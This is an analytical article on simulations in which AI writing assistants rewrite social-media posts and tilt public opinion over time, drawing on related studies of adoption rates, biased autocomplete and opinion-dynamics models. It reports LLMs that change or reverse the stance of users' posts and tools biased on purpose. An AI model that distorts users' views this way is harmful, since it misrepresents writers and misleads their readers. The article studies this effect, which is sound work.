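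Unlike a linear AI, this kind of AI can also give the same population two possible outcomes. With 46% supporters, the average settles at 0.552 if opponents begin at 0.25. But if a news event briefly pushed the opponents above 0.5, the AI would rewrite their posts to express an opinion of 0.9, which would keep their own opinions at about 0.74 after the event.

The real curves are smoother than this, and the simulated users differ in stubbornness and AI use, so the change from a small shift to a large one should be more gradual. But even a smooth curve can exceed the linear ceiling. When everyone starts with the same opinion and the bias is small, the formula for the amplification factor still works with the curve's slope in place of m. With a stubbornness of 0.3, a slope of 1.2 gives a factor of 4.4 and a slope of 1.3 gives 7.8. If the slope is about 1.43 or more, opinions can't settle on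 the steep part of the curve, and they keep moving until they reach a flatter part.

### How much data supports the steep part?

The tipping depends on the middle of the curve, which is probably its least reliable part. Tsirtsis and colleagues plot the individual texts behind each curve but don't report how many scored near 0.5. Climate change has the least data overall, with only 361 labeled tweets, compared with 1,502 sentences on abortion in the UKP collection. The classifiers label 92% of those tweets correctly but score only 0.80 on a measure that weights both sides equally, which suggests that one side has few examples.

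Kernel regression can create a steep section where there are no posts. Suppose a topic has posts that scored 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing in between, and that their rewrites average 0.35 and 0.75. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the fitted curve rises from 0.357 at an original score of 0.45 to 0.743 at 0.55, which is about twice as steep as a straight line between the two groups of posts. A simulated population that passed through the gap would tip because of the fitting method rather than any rewrite the researchers observed.

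How the researchers handled rewrites that changed sides could have a similar effect. Suppose half the rewrites of a borderline post score 0.3 and the other half 0.9. If the fit includes all of them, the average is 0.6, whether the original scored 0.49 or 0.51. If it leaves out the ones that changed sides, the average is 0.3 for the first original and 0.9 for the second, the same sudden jump as in the made-up AI above. If the researchers left those rewrites out, some of the tipping near the midpoint may come from that choice. Including them all could exaggerate the AI's effect, since users would probably catch many of them. Running the simulations with both kinds of curve would show how much of the peak depends on this choice.

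### The average settles, but some users don't

In the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some users kept changing their opinions even though the average settled. Three people and the made-up AI are enough to reproduce this. Maria follows only Ana, Ana follows only Ben, and Ben follows only Maria. Each has a stubbornness of 0.3. Maria's innate opinion is 0.55, and Ana's and Ben's are both 0.45.

| Round | Maria | Ana | Ben | Average |
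|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.345 | 0.765 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.765 | 0.345 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.795 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.345 | 0.765 | 0.495 |

In every round, exactly one of Maria, Ben and Ana reads a post that appears to be at 0.9. The high opinion keeps passing from Maria to Ben to Ana and back to Maria. The average stays the same because someone always holds that high opinion. If all three had a stubbornness of 0.9, Maria would never fall below 0.5 and the others would never rise above it, so their opinions would settle. High stubbornness also made opinions settle in the simulations.

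The researchers don't explain why opinions settled in the Facebook simulation. One plausible reason is that Facebook links go both ways, which makes it harder for an opinion to travel around a ring. Two people who read only each other can still swap opinions endlessly, but this is probably rare in a sample averaging 44 friends per person.

The researchers tested whether users had settled by recording the largest change in any user's opinion in each round. One user among 81,306 whose opinion keeps changing is enough to fail this test, so the result doesn't show whether a handful of users or thousands hadn't settled. It does mean that stopping at the last round is reasonable for measuring the average opinion but arbitrary for some individuals. In the example, Maria's final opinion could be 0.375 or 0.795, depending on when the simulation stopped.

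### Facebook and Google Plus

Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the main simulations on the other two networks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. Long-run opinion again rose with the AI's directional bias, and the shift again varied with stubbornness and the share of supporters. The networks differ greatly in size and density, so this is some evidence that the shift isn't specific to the Twitter sample.

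The agreement between the three networks is less impressive because the simulations assigned opinions at random, so almost everyone in each network reads a fairly representative mix. Users in the Twitter sample read 22 accounts on average. If a user gives equal attention to that many accounts, their average innate opinion is typically within about 0.06 of the population's average. With 127 accounts, as on Google Plus, it is within about 0.02. Placing like-minded people near one another would be a harder test, since differences between the networks could then affect the outcome more.

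The study also doesn't test whether an LLM that reverses fewer posts than Gemma, such as gpt-5.6-luna, would tip a nearly balanced population in the same way.

### When stubbornness and AI use can change

The researchers ran the extended model on the Twitter network for the six tweet topics. They varied how quickly users become less stubborn when they read very different opinions (stubbornness flexibility) and how quickly AI use falls as users become more opinionated (adoption flexibility).

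Both results are the opposite of what we would expect from the main model. Greater stubbornness flexibility makes people less stubborn, which should increase the drift, but the long-run average moved less in the direction of the AI's bias. Greater adoption flexibility reduces AI use, which should decrease the drift, but the average moved further. Tsirtsis and colleagues report both results for every topic, with opinion moving down on atheism and up on the other five. They don't explain either result.

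The result for stubbornness may have little to do with the AI. The researchers report the long-run average opinion in these simulations, not its difference from a run without AI, and flexible stubbornness can change the average even without AI. In a population with 40% supporters, supporters are further from the typical post than opponents, so they lose more of their stubbornness. Suppose everyone starts with a stubbornness of 0.3, which then falls by half the distance between what they read and their innate opinion. If everyone reads a representative mix and nobody uses the AI, supporters end up with a stubbornness of about 0.11 and opponents with about 0.24. The average opinion falls from 0.45 to about 0.36.

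This pull toward the majority could hide part of an upward drift, but it can't explain the result for atheism. The AI also pushes opinion on atheism down, so a stronger pull toward the opponents should have added to the drift.

The result for adoption is more puzzling, because changing how people use the AI can't affect a population that doesn't have it. The AI may shift some opinionated users' posts in the opposite direction to its overall effect. Suppose half of a population is at 0.20 and half at 0.45, and the AI makes their posts read as 0.10 and 0.60. The average post is at 0.325 without AI and at 0.35 if everyone uses it. If only the strong opponents, at 0.20, stop using it, the average rises to 0.40, because their posts no longer overstate their opposition.

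This explanation would fit some of the study's examples. On atheism, for instance, Ministral made a tweet quoting the Ten Commandments more openly religious, lowering its score from 0.242 to 0.065. But that edit goes in the same direction as the overall bias. For the explanation to work on atheism, the AI would have to make strong supporters look even more supportive. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results on feminism, where Gemma turned most opposing tweets into supporting ones, unless the fitted curve left those reversals out.

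## How do the assumed values compare with what is known about people?

The size of the simulated drift depends heavily on two values that Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed. In their main runs, 60% of users have an AI edit every post they write, and users give an average weight of 0.3 to their innate opinions. There are now estimates of AI use on real platforms, at least for longer posts, but the weight people give their innate opinions is much harder to measure. The model also assumes that users who adopt the AI accept every edit and that the edits don't change their own minds. Researchers have run experiments on both assumptions.

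### How many posts involve AI?

The simulation picks adopters at random, so about 60% of the posts that users read have gone through the AI. The closest real-world figure is the share of posts in people's feeds that AI has written or edited.

The largest recent estimate is for LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. The detector sorts texts into four classes, from human-written to AI-generated. It classified 23% of the posts as AI-generated and 15% as human-written, leaving about 62% in the two classes between them.

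Those middle classes are hard to interpret. When the researchers ran the detector on 109,355 posts from before ChatGPT, it classed only 42% as human-written, and it classed 7% as AI-generated. If it still classes 42% of the posts that people write alone as human-written, and never puts an AI-edited post in that class, then the 15% classed as human-written in the newer sample would mean that people wrote about 37% of posts alone and had some help from AI with the other 63%. A similar correction lowers the AI-generated share from 23% to about 18%.

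The 63% figure is close to the assumed 60%, but it is uncertain because the old and new posts came from different data providers and because people may have started to write more like chatbots without using one.

Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, analyzed about a million posts that users of its browser extension who had agreed to share their data scrolled past in their feeds over two months, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The table gives the share that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated from April to June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*.

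| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The figure across everything Pangram scanned was 13.8%, according to its report, as quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, considers the results a lower bound because people who install an AI detector probably avoid accounts that post AI text. The table also leaves out posts that AI only edited, which are the main subject of the Oxford study. Pangram, for example, classed 25% of articles on X as fully AI-generated and another 23% as AI-assisted. But some fully AI-generated posts come from automated accounts and don't represent any person's opinion.

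None of these figures cover posts under 50 words, which give a detector too little text to analyze. Tweets were limited to 140 characters in 2016, so nearly all the tweets in the Oxford data are too short. Pangram found that longer posts were generally more likely to be AI-generated and that comments were less likely, so the share among short posts on X is probably below 9%.

AI also seems to be less common in posts about politics. Wu and colleagues found that the fifth of LinkedIn authors who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, against 5.9% for the fifth who used it least. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied candidates for office in the United States from 2023 to 2025. Their detector classed 8.2% of the candidates' longer posts on X as AI-generated or mixed.

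This figure probably misses some light editing. Of 129 candidates who had reported spending money on AI tools, 48% had no content that the researchers' detectors identified as AI, though many of the tools the candidates paid for were for contacting voters rather than for writing. Pangram also helped develop the detectors behind the LinkedIn and campaign estimates, so a flaw in its methods could affect all three sets of results.

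For short posts on contested topics, an adoption share of 0.1 to 0.3 therefore looks more realistic at present than 0.6, though this may change. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. If the share of posts rose at that rate from 25%, it would reach 60% in a little over four years.

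### What happened to LinkedIn's tool

LinkedIn's post-improvement button may account for little of the AI text on the platform. Ryan Roslansky, LinkedIn's chief executive at the time, told Bloomberg that the tool was "not as popular as I thought it would be", Entrepreneur reports. He attributed this to the risk to members' professional reputations if others recognized a post as AI-generated. Yet LinkedIn had the highest share of AI text of the five platforms that Pangram measured. Presumably many members paste in text from a chatbot instead.

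On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it was removing the button. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a proofreading feature would replace it, and that members could now flag posts they considered low-quality or too reliant on AI. LinkedIn's product chief said the proofreader "does not change your voice", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*.

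Removing the button may do little to reduce a drift, because members can still use chatbots and most of the models in the Oxford study lean the same way. An AI proofreader isn't necessarily neutral either, since Jaques and colleagues found that LLMs changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

LinkedIn's other change could matter more. Engadget reports that posts flagged as slop will reach fewer people, which would lower their influence weight in the model. Before this change, AI use seemed to increase a post's reach. When Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author, those that scored 0.1 higher on a 0–1 scale of AI use received 1.5% more reactions and comments, mainly because they tended to be longer and were less likely to contain a link.

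Over the whole scale, that adds up to about 16% more engagement. If attention rose by the same amount, AI posts that made up 30% of a feed would get about 33% of the attention. The study is observational, so AI may not be the cause of the extra engagement. Authors who care more about popularity may use more AI on the posts they care about most.

### What lower adoption does to the drift

The linear example from earlier gives a rough idea of how much adoption matters. Everyone starts at 0.40, the AI has an m of 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.9, and adopters are spread at random. When a fraction φ of users adopt the AI, the average post changes as if everyone used a weaker AI, with m replaced by:

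1 − φ(1 − m)

With 60% adoption, m rises from 0.9 to 0.94, and with 10% adoption, to 0.99. The formula for the amplification factor then gives the following shifts, which are approximations from the linear model, not results of the Oxford simulations.

| Adoption share (φ) | Shift when stubbornness is 0.3 | Shift when stubbornness is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
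| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Reducing adoption from 60% to 10% removes more than four-fifths of the shift. If stubbornness is also set to 0.6, only about a twentieth of the original shift remains.

Lower adoption also makes the sudden tipping near an even split less likely. With a stubbornness of 0.3, a population tips when the curve linking users' opinions to the posts others read has a slope of about 1.43 or more. Unedited posts have a slope of 1, so they make the average curve less steep. To cause tipping, the curve for AI-rewritten posts must have a slope of about 1.7 at 60% adoption and about 5.3 at 10% adoption. The largest shifts in the simulations may therefore depend on high adoption even more than the table suggests.

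Real adopters are concentrated in some groups rather than spread at random. Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores among authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and the United Kingdom. If the population in the example consisted of two equal groups that read only their own members' posts, and everyone in the first group but only 20% of the second used the AI, overall adoption would still be 60%. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the first group would shift by 0.095 and the second by 0.022. The average shift would be 0.058, almost the same as before, but most of it would come from the first group.

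### How stubborn are people?

Researchers in this field commonly assume a value for stubbornness. In a worked example, *Opinion Dynamics* draws each person's openness to influence at random, with every value equally likely. If the values range from 0 to 1, average stubbornness is 0.5. At that level, 60% adoption in the linear example would produce a shift of 0.028 instead of 0.061.

In their 2019 group experiments, Friedkin and colleagues measured stubbornness by how many chips students kept for themselves. But those students were trying to reach agreement, so values from such experiments may be too low for contested topics such as abortion.

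*Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, a 2026 paper on checking the model against data, notes that researchers using online data often can't observe an opinion as a number and may see only whether a person is for or against something.

Suppose an opponent starts at 0.25 and reads posts that average 0.45. With a stubbornness of 0.3, her opinion moves to 0.39, and with a stubbornness of 0.6, it moves to 0.33. She would vote "against" in both cases, so her vote can't show which value is right.

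An experiment by Röttger and colleagues allows a rough check of the assumed values. They asked 7,996 readers how much they agreed with political proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph about each one. Paragraphs written with AI assistance moved readers 1.41 points further toward the writer's side than paragraphs the same writers wrote without it.

In the researchers' main study, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme. If a user read only one post, the Oxford model with a stubbornness of 0.3 would turn that difference into a shift of about 3.2 points. A shift of 1.41 points corresponds to a stubbornness of about 0.7.

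This figure is rough because the scale for how extreme a writer seems differs from the scale for agreement, and because the AI-assisted paragraphs were also clearer and more informative, which may have persuaded some readers. The experiment measured opinions right after people read one paragraph by a stranger. Months of reading friends' posts could have a larger effect, or each small shift could fade before the next one.

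The result does support one part of the model, because readers moved more when the AI had distorted the writing more. The AI version moved readers 2.87 points further than the human one in the pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion, with no significant difference in the pairs with the least. But readers moved toward whichever side the writer was on, so many of these shifts could cancel out across a population.

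The large user study that Tsirtsis and colleagues call for could also estimate how stubborn people are if users repeatedly reported their opinions on a scale.

### Do writers accept the edits?

Participants in the main study by Röttger and colleagues behaved much like the simulated adopters. They rarely changed the AI's paragraph. When asked which version they would rather use to explain their opinion, they chose the AI's in 63% of 4,503 cases and their own in 16%. In just over half of the cases where they chose the AI's, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

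If the adopters in the linear example rejected 16% of edits, the effective adoption share would fall from 60% to about 51%, and the shift would fall from 0.061 to 0.053. Occasional rejections therefore make little difference, unless people mostly reject the edits that change their stance the most. Röttger and colleagues note that people may check AI text more carefully when they have more at stake than participants in a study. A public post under the writer's own name could be such a case.

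Most of the writers didn't want AI to make their political views look more extreme. On average, they rated such a change 35 out of 100 for acceptability. To find out whether writers had failed to notice the change, the researchers gave another 669 writers the same task and showed some of them a warning, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". These writers had to acknowledge the warning before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

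In *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 study of people who wrote with an AI assistant, one participant recognized that their text had moved away from their original stance but was comfortable with this because they could have rejected the suggestions.

Changing the AI worked better than warning the writers, but writers liked the results less. Röttger and colleagues had the AI write several versions of each paragraph and used trained models to pick the one that best preserved the writer's stance. This reduced the increase in apparent extremity by 55%. However, writers preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, partly because the chosen versions sounded less confident and less clear. A company that wants people to use its writing tool therefore has a reason not to correct the distortion.

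### Do writers change their own minds?

In the Oxford model, an edited post affects only the people who read it. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether biased AI suggestions also change the writer's opinion. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*.

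Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI that offered to complete their sentences. The researchers had instructed the AI to favor one side. For example, when a participant began a sentence with "In my view", the AI suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

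Afterwards, participants gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who hadn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift appeared even among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI support thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

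Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after the writing task didn't prevent the shift in attitudes. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than arguments that participants only read. The researchers' explanation is that people who write out a biased view can come to hold it themselves.

A half-point shift on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the scale's length, so it would be about 0.12 on the Oxford scale. That is about twice the 0.061 that the linear example produces after many rounds with 60% adoption. But the researchers made this AI biased on purpose, and it offered new arguments while people were still working out what to write. A tool that polishes a finished post may have less effect on its author because it comes in later. Naaman told Science News that, for a similar reason, he writes down his own thoughts before asking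 AI for help.

Even a smaller effect on writers would add to the simulated drift. Suppose that in each round of the linear example, every adopter's opinion also moves by half of the change the AI made to their own post. With 60% adoption and a stubbornness of 0.3, the average shift rises from 0.061 to 0.095. Adopters shift by 0.103 and everyone else by 0.083, whereas in the original simulations both groups drift by about the same amount. The one-half figure is arbitrary, but leaving out the effect on writers could matter about as much as a large error in the adoption share.

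### How do readers respond?

In the model, an edited post has the same influence as an unedited one. Röttger and colleagues tested whether readers trust the two equally, using a game with real money. Each of 802 readers received 20 pence per round and decided how much of it to give to a paragraph's author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times what they gave and could return some of it, so a reader who trusted the author had a reason to give more.

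Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average, and 2.49 pence more for the paragraphs that the AI had distorted most. If people also give more weight to the opinions of writers they trust, public opinion would shift more than it did in the simulations.

The readers in this experiment didn't know AI was involved. Wu and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who believed AI had helped write a message judged both the message and its sender more negatively. The same edit could therefore raise or lower a writer's influence, depending on whether readers notice it.

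AI summaries of discussions can affect readers in other ways. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 participants simulated discussion threads and tested two kinds of summary. A summary giving the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed made participants conform more to the majority than reading the comments alone did. In polarized threads, a summary describing the discussion in words made opinion look more balanced than it was, and participants changed their opinions less.

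In the Oxford model, a written summary of this kind would act like an AI with a neutral point near 0.5. It could weaken the drift on a platform that also offered a tilted writing tool. The largest simulated shifts occurred when the AI favored a side slightly in the minority. A display of percentages would at first work against that side. But if the summary counted edited posts, and the edits made the smaller side look like the majority, the display would start to push opinion in the same direction as the AI.

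## Do other models of AI in social networks predict the same drift?

Tsirtsis and colleagues know of no earlier work on how an AI's bias builds up when it edits messages between people who influence one another. No other model therefore repeats their simulations, but several researchers have added AI systems or media outlets to models of social networks. They made different choices about whom people listen to, whether the AI sends its own messages, or whether it learns from its users. An experiment with human participants also tested whether AI assistance changes who stays in contact with whom.

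### When people ignore distant views

In the Oxford model, readers take in posts from everyone they follow, however strongly they disagree, whereas in bounded-confidence models people ignore opinions too far from their own. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published one of the best-known versions in 2002. In that version, each person has a tolerance, and their new opinion is the average of their own and every opinion they encounter within that tolerance.

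In such a model, AI editing can change whom people listen to. Suppose Tom has an opinion of 0.35 and a tolerance of 0.2. He follows Nina, who is at 0.50, and Paul, who is at 0.10. Tom listens to Nina, because they are 0.15 apart, but ignores Paul, who is 0.25 away. Now suppose an AI makes Nina's post look like 0.62 and Paul's like 0.20. Tom now ignores Nina, who appears to be 0.27 away, and listens to Paul, who appears to be 0.15 away.

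| Whose post the AI edits | Whom Tom hears | Tom's new opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Nina | 0.425 |
| Only Nina's | Nobody | 0.350 |
| Only Paul's | Nina and Paul | 0.350 |
| Both | Paul | 0.275 |

Every edit in the table makes a post more favorable, but each one leaves Tom less favorable than he would have been without the AI. This can't happen in a single round of the Oxford model, where raising the opinions a reader sees always raises the reader's next opinion. Smaller edits still raise Tom's opinion. If the AI had raised Nina's post only to 0.54, Tom would have heard it and moved to 0.445.

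Bounded confidence doesn't necessarily make the drift smaller, though, because the Hegselmann-Krause model has no innate opinions to pull people back. Suppose a large group of users all start at 0.30, and the AI is the linear one from Maria's example, with a neutral point of 0.9. Their posts appear at 0.36, well within a tolerance of 0.2, so everyone hears them and moves to about 0.36. In the next round, their posts appear at about 0.41. The group reaches about 0.69 after ten rounds and 0.83 after twenty, and eventually approaches 0.9. In the Oxford model, with a stubbornness of 0.3, the same group would stop at about 0.41.

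If the tolerance were only 0.05, the group would stay at 0.30, because the edits would make even people with identical opinions seem too far apart to listen to each other. Bounded confidence can therefore reverse, enlarge or block the drift, depending on the size of the edits and whether people stay attached to their starting opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues leave other models of opinion change, including bounded confidence, to future work.

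### When the AI has its own opinion

In *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023), Li, Su and colleagues used a bounded confidence model to study chatbots that people consult for answers. The same six researchers published a paper on the subject in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, and Tsirtsis and colleagues discuss it as related work. In the 2023 model, the LLM is a separate participant whose opinion never changes, and it doesn't edit anyone's messages.

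The model has three kinds of people. Some listen only to their neighbors, some listen to both their neighbors and the LLM, and some simply hold the LLM's opinion. For the first kind, the rule is:

new opinion = s × current opinion + (1 − s) × weighted average of neighbors within tolerance

Here s is a person's stubbornness, meaning attachment to their current opinion, not their innate one. It slows changes in opinion without pulling people back to where they began. People who partly rely on the LLM include its opinion in the average only if it is within their tolerance. Well-connected neighbors get more weight, and the LLM gets as much as a person connected to everyone.

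Li and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people on random networks. Each person started with an opinion chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They tried 7,986 combinations of tolerance, LLM opinion and shares of the three kinds of people, running each 100 times. Average opinion moved toward the LLM's opinion, which supports the direction of the Oxford projection.

They found no significant correlation between the change in opinion and the share of people using the LLM, but adoption could still matter. Their combinations include as many positive LLM opinions as negative ones, so extra users push average opinion up in some runs and down in others, and these effects can cancel out in a correlation across all runs. The largest changes came when about 80% of people partly relied on an LLM with an extreme opinion.

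Tolerance limits a chatbot more than an editing tool. In the benchmark simulation, the LLM's opinion is −1 and the tolerance is 0.4, equivalent to Tom's 0.2 on the Oxford scale. At first, the LLM can influence only people between −1 and −0.6, about a fifth of those who partly rely on it. An editing tool starts from what a neighbor wrote, so a small edit can influence people who would ignore the AI's own opinion. Tom would ignore a chatbot at 0.9, but a post that the AI had moved from 0.40 to 0.45 could still influence him.

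The results differ more on whether AI makes people think alike. In the Oxford model, a linear AI makes the opinions expressed in posts more alike, and in the earlier example with two camps it also brought people's own opinions slightly closer together. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, was 0.267 when nobody used the LLM and 0.370 when everyone partly relied on it. The researchers describe this as 38.6% more diversity, but standard deviation is highest when half the group is at each extreme, so some of the increase could be polarization.

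There is still little experimental evidence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary findings by Gaubert and colleagues that networks mixing humans and AI end up less polarized. It also cites work by Glickman and Sharot in which interaction with AI amplified small errors of judgment. The second finding is consistent with the idea that a small bias can grow, but it concerns people interacting directly with an AI.

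Li and colleagues also tested whether adding people with fixed opinions could counter the shift toward the LLM. They set the LLM's opinion at −1 and gave each round a 10% chance of adding two such people, or about 20 over 100 rounds. Newcomers with the opposite opinion reduced the shift, and those with neutral or randomly chosen opinions worked about as well.

### When two sources pull in opposite directions

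Out and colleagues' work on a single fixed media outlet supports the idea of the AI as an "invisible neighbor". They also studied two competing outlets in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where each user follows one of the two. One outlet's opinion is a set percentage above the population's average innate opinion, and the other's is the same percentage below it.

Suppose users' average innate opinion is 0.40 and the two outlets are at 0.60 and 0.20. Each user has nine friends and gives equal weight to their innate opinion, each friend and their outlet. The influence of friends cancels out in the average, so the population settles halfway between its average innate opinion and the average opinion of the outlets people follow. If each outlet has half the users, both averages are 0.40 and the population's average stays there. If 60% follow the higher outlet, the outlet average is 0.44 and the population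 settles at 0.42.

Opposing AI tools could cancel out in a similar way. In the linear example that starts at 0.40, an AI with a neutral point of 0.9 raises the average by 0.095 if everyone uses it. If a random half of users switched to an equally strong tool with a neutral point of 0.1, the average would rise by only 0.019. Tools with neutral points of 0.7 and 0.1 would cancel exactly, because the starting average is midway between them. The projected shift would therefore be smaller if companies' tools leaned in different directions, but the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly lean the same way.

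Out and colleagues then let opinions settle repeatedly, with the outlets updating their bias after each period. In networks where all users had the same number of friends, almost everyone ended up near one end of the scale when one outlet was stronger, and the number of periods this took didn't grow with the size of the network. In their experiments on these networks, one extra follower could be enough to produce this result.

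This drift is much larger than the one in the Oxford simulations because the outlets' opinions move too, while the Oxford AI keeps the same curve for all 100 rounds. If a company kept adjusting its tool to sound a little more favorable than the current average post, the tool's neutral point would rise along with public opinion, and the drift might not level off where it does in the simulations.

### When the AI learns from its users

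Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, studied an AI that changes by learning from people's opinions. Their example is a platform that predicts what users think about an issue and recommends videos and articles to match. The recommendations influence the users, who then influence one another, and the platform retrains its AI on their updated opinions.

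Each cycle begins with a mixture of a person's innate opinion and the platform's prediction:

starting opinion = (1 − β) × innate opinion + β × prediction

β is the person's openness to the platform. People then influence one another by the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with this mixture in place of the innate opinion. In the simplest case, the platform observes everyone's resulting opinion perfectly and uses it as the next prediction.

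Suppose Ruth starts with an opinion of 0.2 and Karl with 0.8. They listen only to each other, and each has a stubbornness of 0.3. The table gives their opinions once both the conversation and the retraining have settled. The last column comes from a version of the model in which every prediction is 0.02 too high.

| Openness to the platform (β) | Ruth | Karl | Average | Average with the 0.02 error |
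|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.447 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.680 |

Accurate predictions bring Ruth and Karl closer together but don't move their average. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner proved the same for any connected network where everyone has the same number of friends and is equally open to influence. As β approaches 1, people approach complete agreement, even though they would keep disagreeing without the platform. An AI can therefore strongly influence people without pushing a population toward either side.

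Once the predictions contain a consistent error, the average drifts. When β is 0.9, the 0.02 error becomes a shift of 0.18, nine times as large, because each retraining carries over most of the previous shift and adds the error again. Nine is also the maximum amplification in the linear Oxford model when stubbornness is 0.1. In both cases, innate opinions keep only a tenth of the weight. Both models predict that a small, persistent bias can grow when that weight is low.

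The researchers tested a related kind of tilt by steering selected people. They proved that in a network where everyone is connected, steering one person moves others further when the rest of the population is more open to the platform. In a simulation on a sample of 2,163 users of Pokec, a social network, they steered 10% of users toward an opinion of 1. The opinion of one user who was completely closed to the platform moved further with each retraining because the people around that user had changed.

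An AI that learns can also carry influence between people who aren't connected to each other, which the Oxford model doesn't allow. ELLIS Institute Tübingen gives the example of a shopper who browses five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who then browses the same five is likely to see that laptop recommended.

These simulations have the advantage of starting from opinions people had expressed, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues drew opinions at random. The Oxford researchers used Pokec users' descriptions of their attitude to smoking and the star ratings that 1,789 Yelp users gave an oyster restaurant. But they had to assume how open people are to the platform, and chose an average of about 0.9 for their standard setting. A lower value would leave more disagreement and, if the AI were biased, produce less drift.

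Two other models suggest that the structure of the network matters more when AI learns from its users. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds to DeGroot's model an AI that combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. The AI has no fixed opinion, but it can move the eventual consensus by giving some people's beliefs more weight in training. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) concludes that distortions last longer in networks where people mostly interact with others like themselves, so retraining has more time to pick them up and spread them. The Oxford simulations include neither retraining nor clusters of like-minded users, and both omissions could make them understate the drift.

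### When people can leave the conversation

All these models keep the network fixed. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) tested what happens when people can choose whom they talk to. They ran an experiment rather than a simulation, with 711 people in the United States across 80 online sessions.

Each session had between 6 and 15 participants, who discussed a political topic in small chat groups for four rounds of three minutes. The researchers picked the topic on which the session's opinions were most evenly spread. Participants could move between groups, and some received suggested messages from an LLM. One version of the LLM helped users express their own stance, while another also took the rest of the group's views into account. The researchers measured segregation by how much people clustered in groups with others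 who shared their stance.

Segregation stayed about the same with the LLM that focused on the user's own stance, although the researchers had expected it might rise. It fell significantly with the LLM that considered the group. That version made conversations more positive, which helped groups with mixed opinions stay together, even though many participants used few or none of its suggestions.

The tools in the Oxford study are closer to the first version, since their instructions were to keep the user's voice and meaning. The result therefore gives mild support for keeping links fixed in the Oxford simulations. But the participants were strangers who talked for 12 minutes in total, and a tool that had no visible effect on their choices could still affect whom people follow over several years.

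A tool like the second version could change the drift by changing who reads whom. In the earlier example with two groups that differ in stubbornness, average opinion shifted more when each group read only its own members, so less segregation would reduce the drift. The Oxford simulations can't include this effect because their users are already mixed at random.

Huq and colleagues also told some participants to use the group-focused approach themselves, without AI. This had no detectable effect on segregation. But they ran that test in May 2026 and the main experiment in July and August 2025, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain part of the contrast.

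### Models that few researchers have tested

Critics say that opinion-dynamics researchers seldom test their models against data. Friedkin and Bullo wrote in 2017 that only the Friedkin-Johnsen model had been through a consistent series of experiments, which implies that other models, including bounded confidence, had not. By that measure, Tsirtsis and colleagues started from a better-supported rule than Li and colleagues did, though the AI editing they added to it is untested.

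Other critics object that simulations of this kind are "largely disconnected from the specific messages exchanged among interacting individuals", as Zhong, Japkowicz and colleagues write in *A parameter-free model for the online spread of far-right messages*. The Oxford study partly avoids this problem, because its AI transformation is based on rewrites of posts that people had written. Once a simulation starts, however, users exchange only numbers, so a joke and a threat with the same opinion score would affect each user in the same way.

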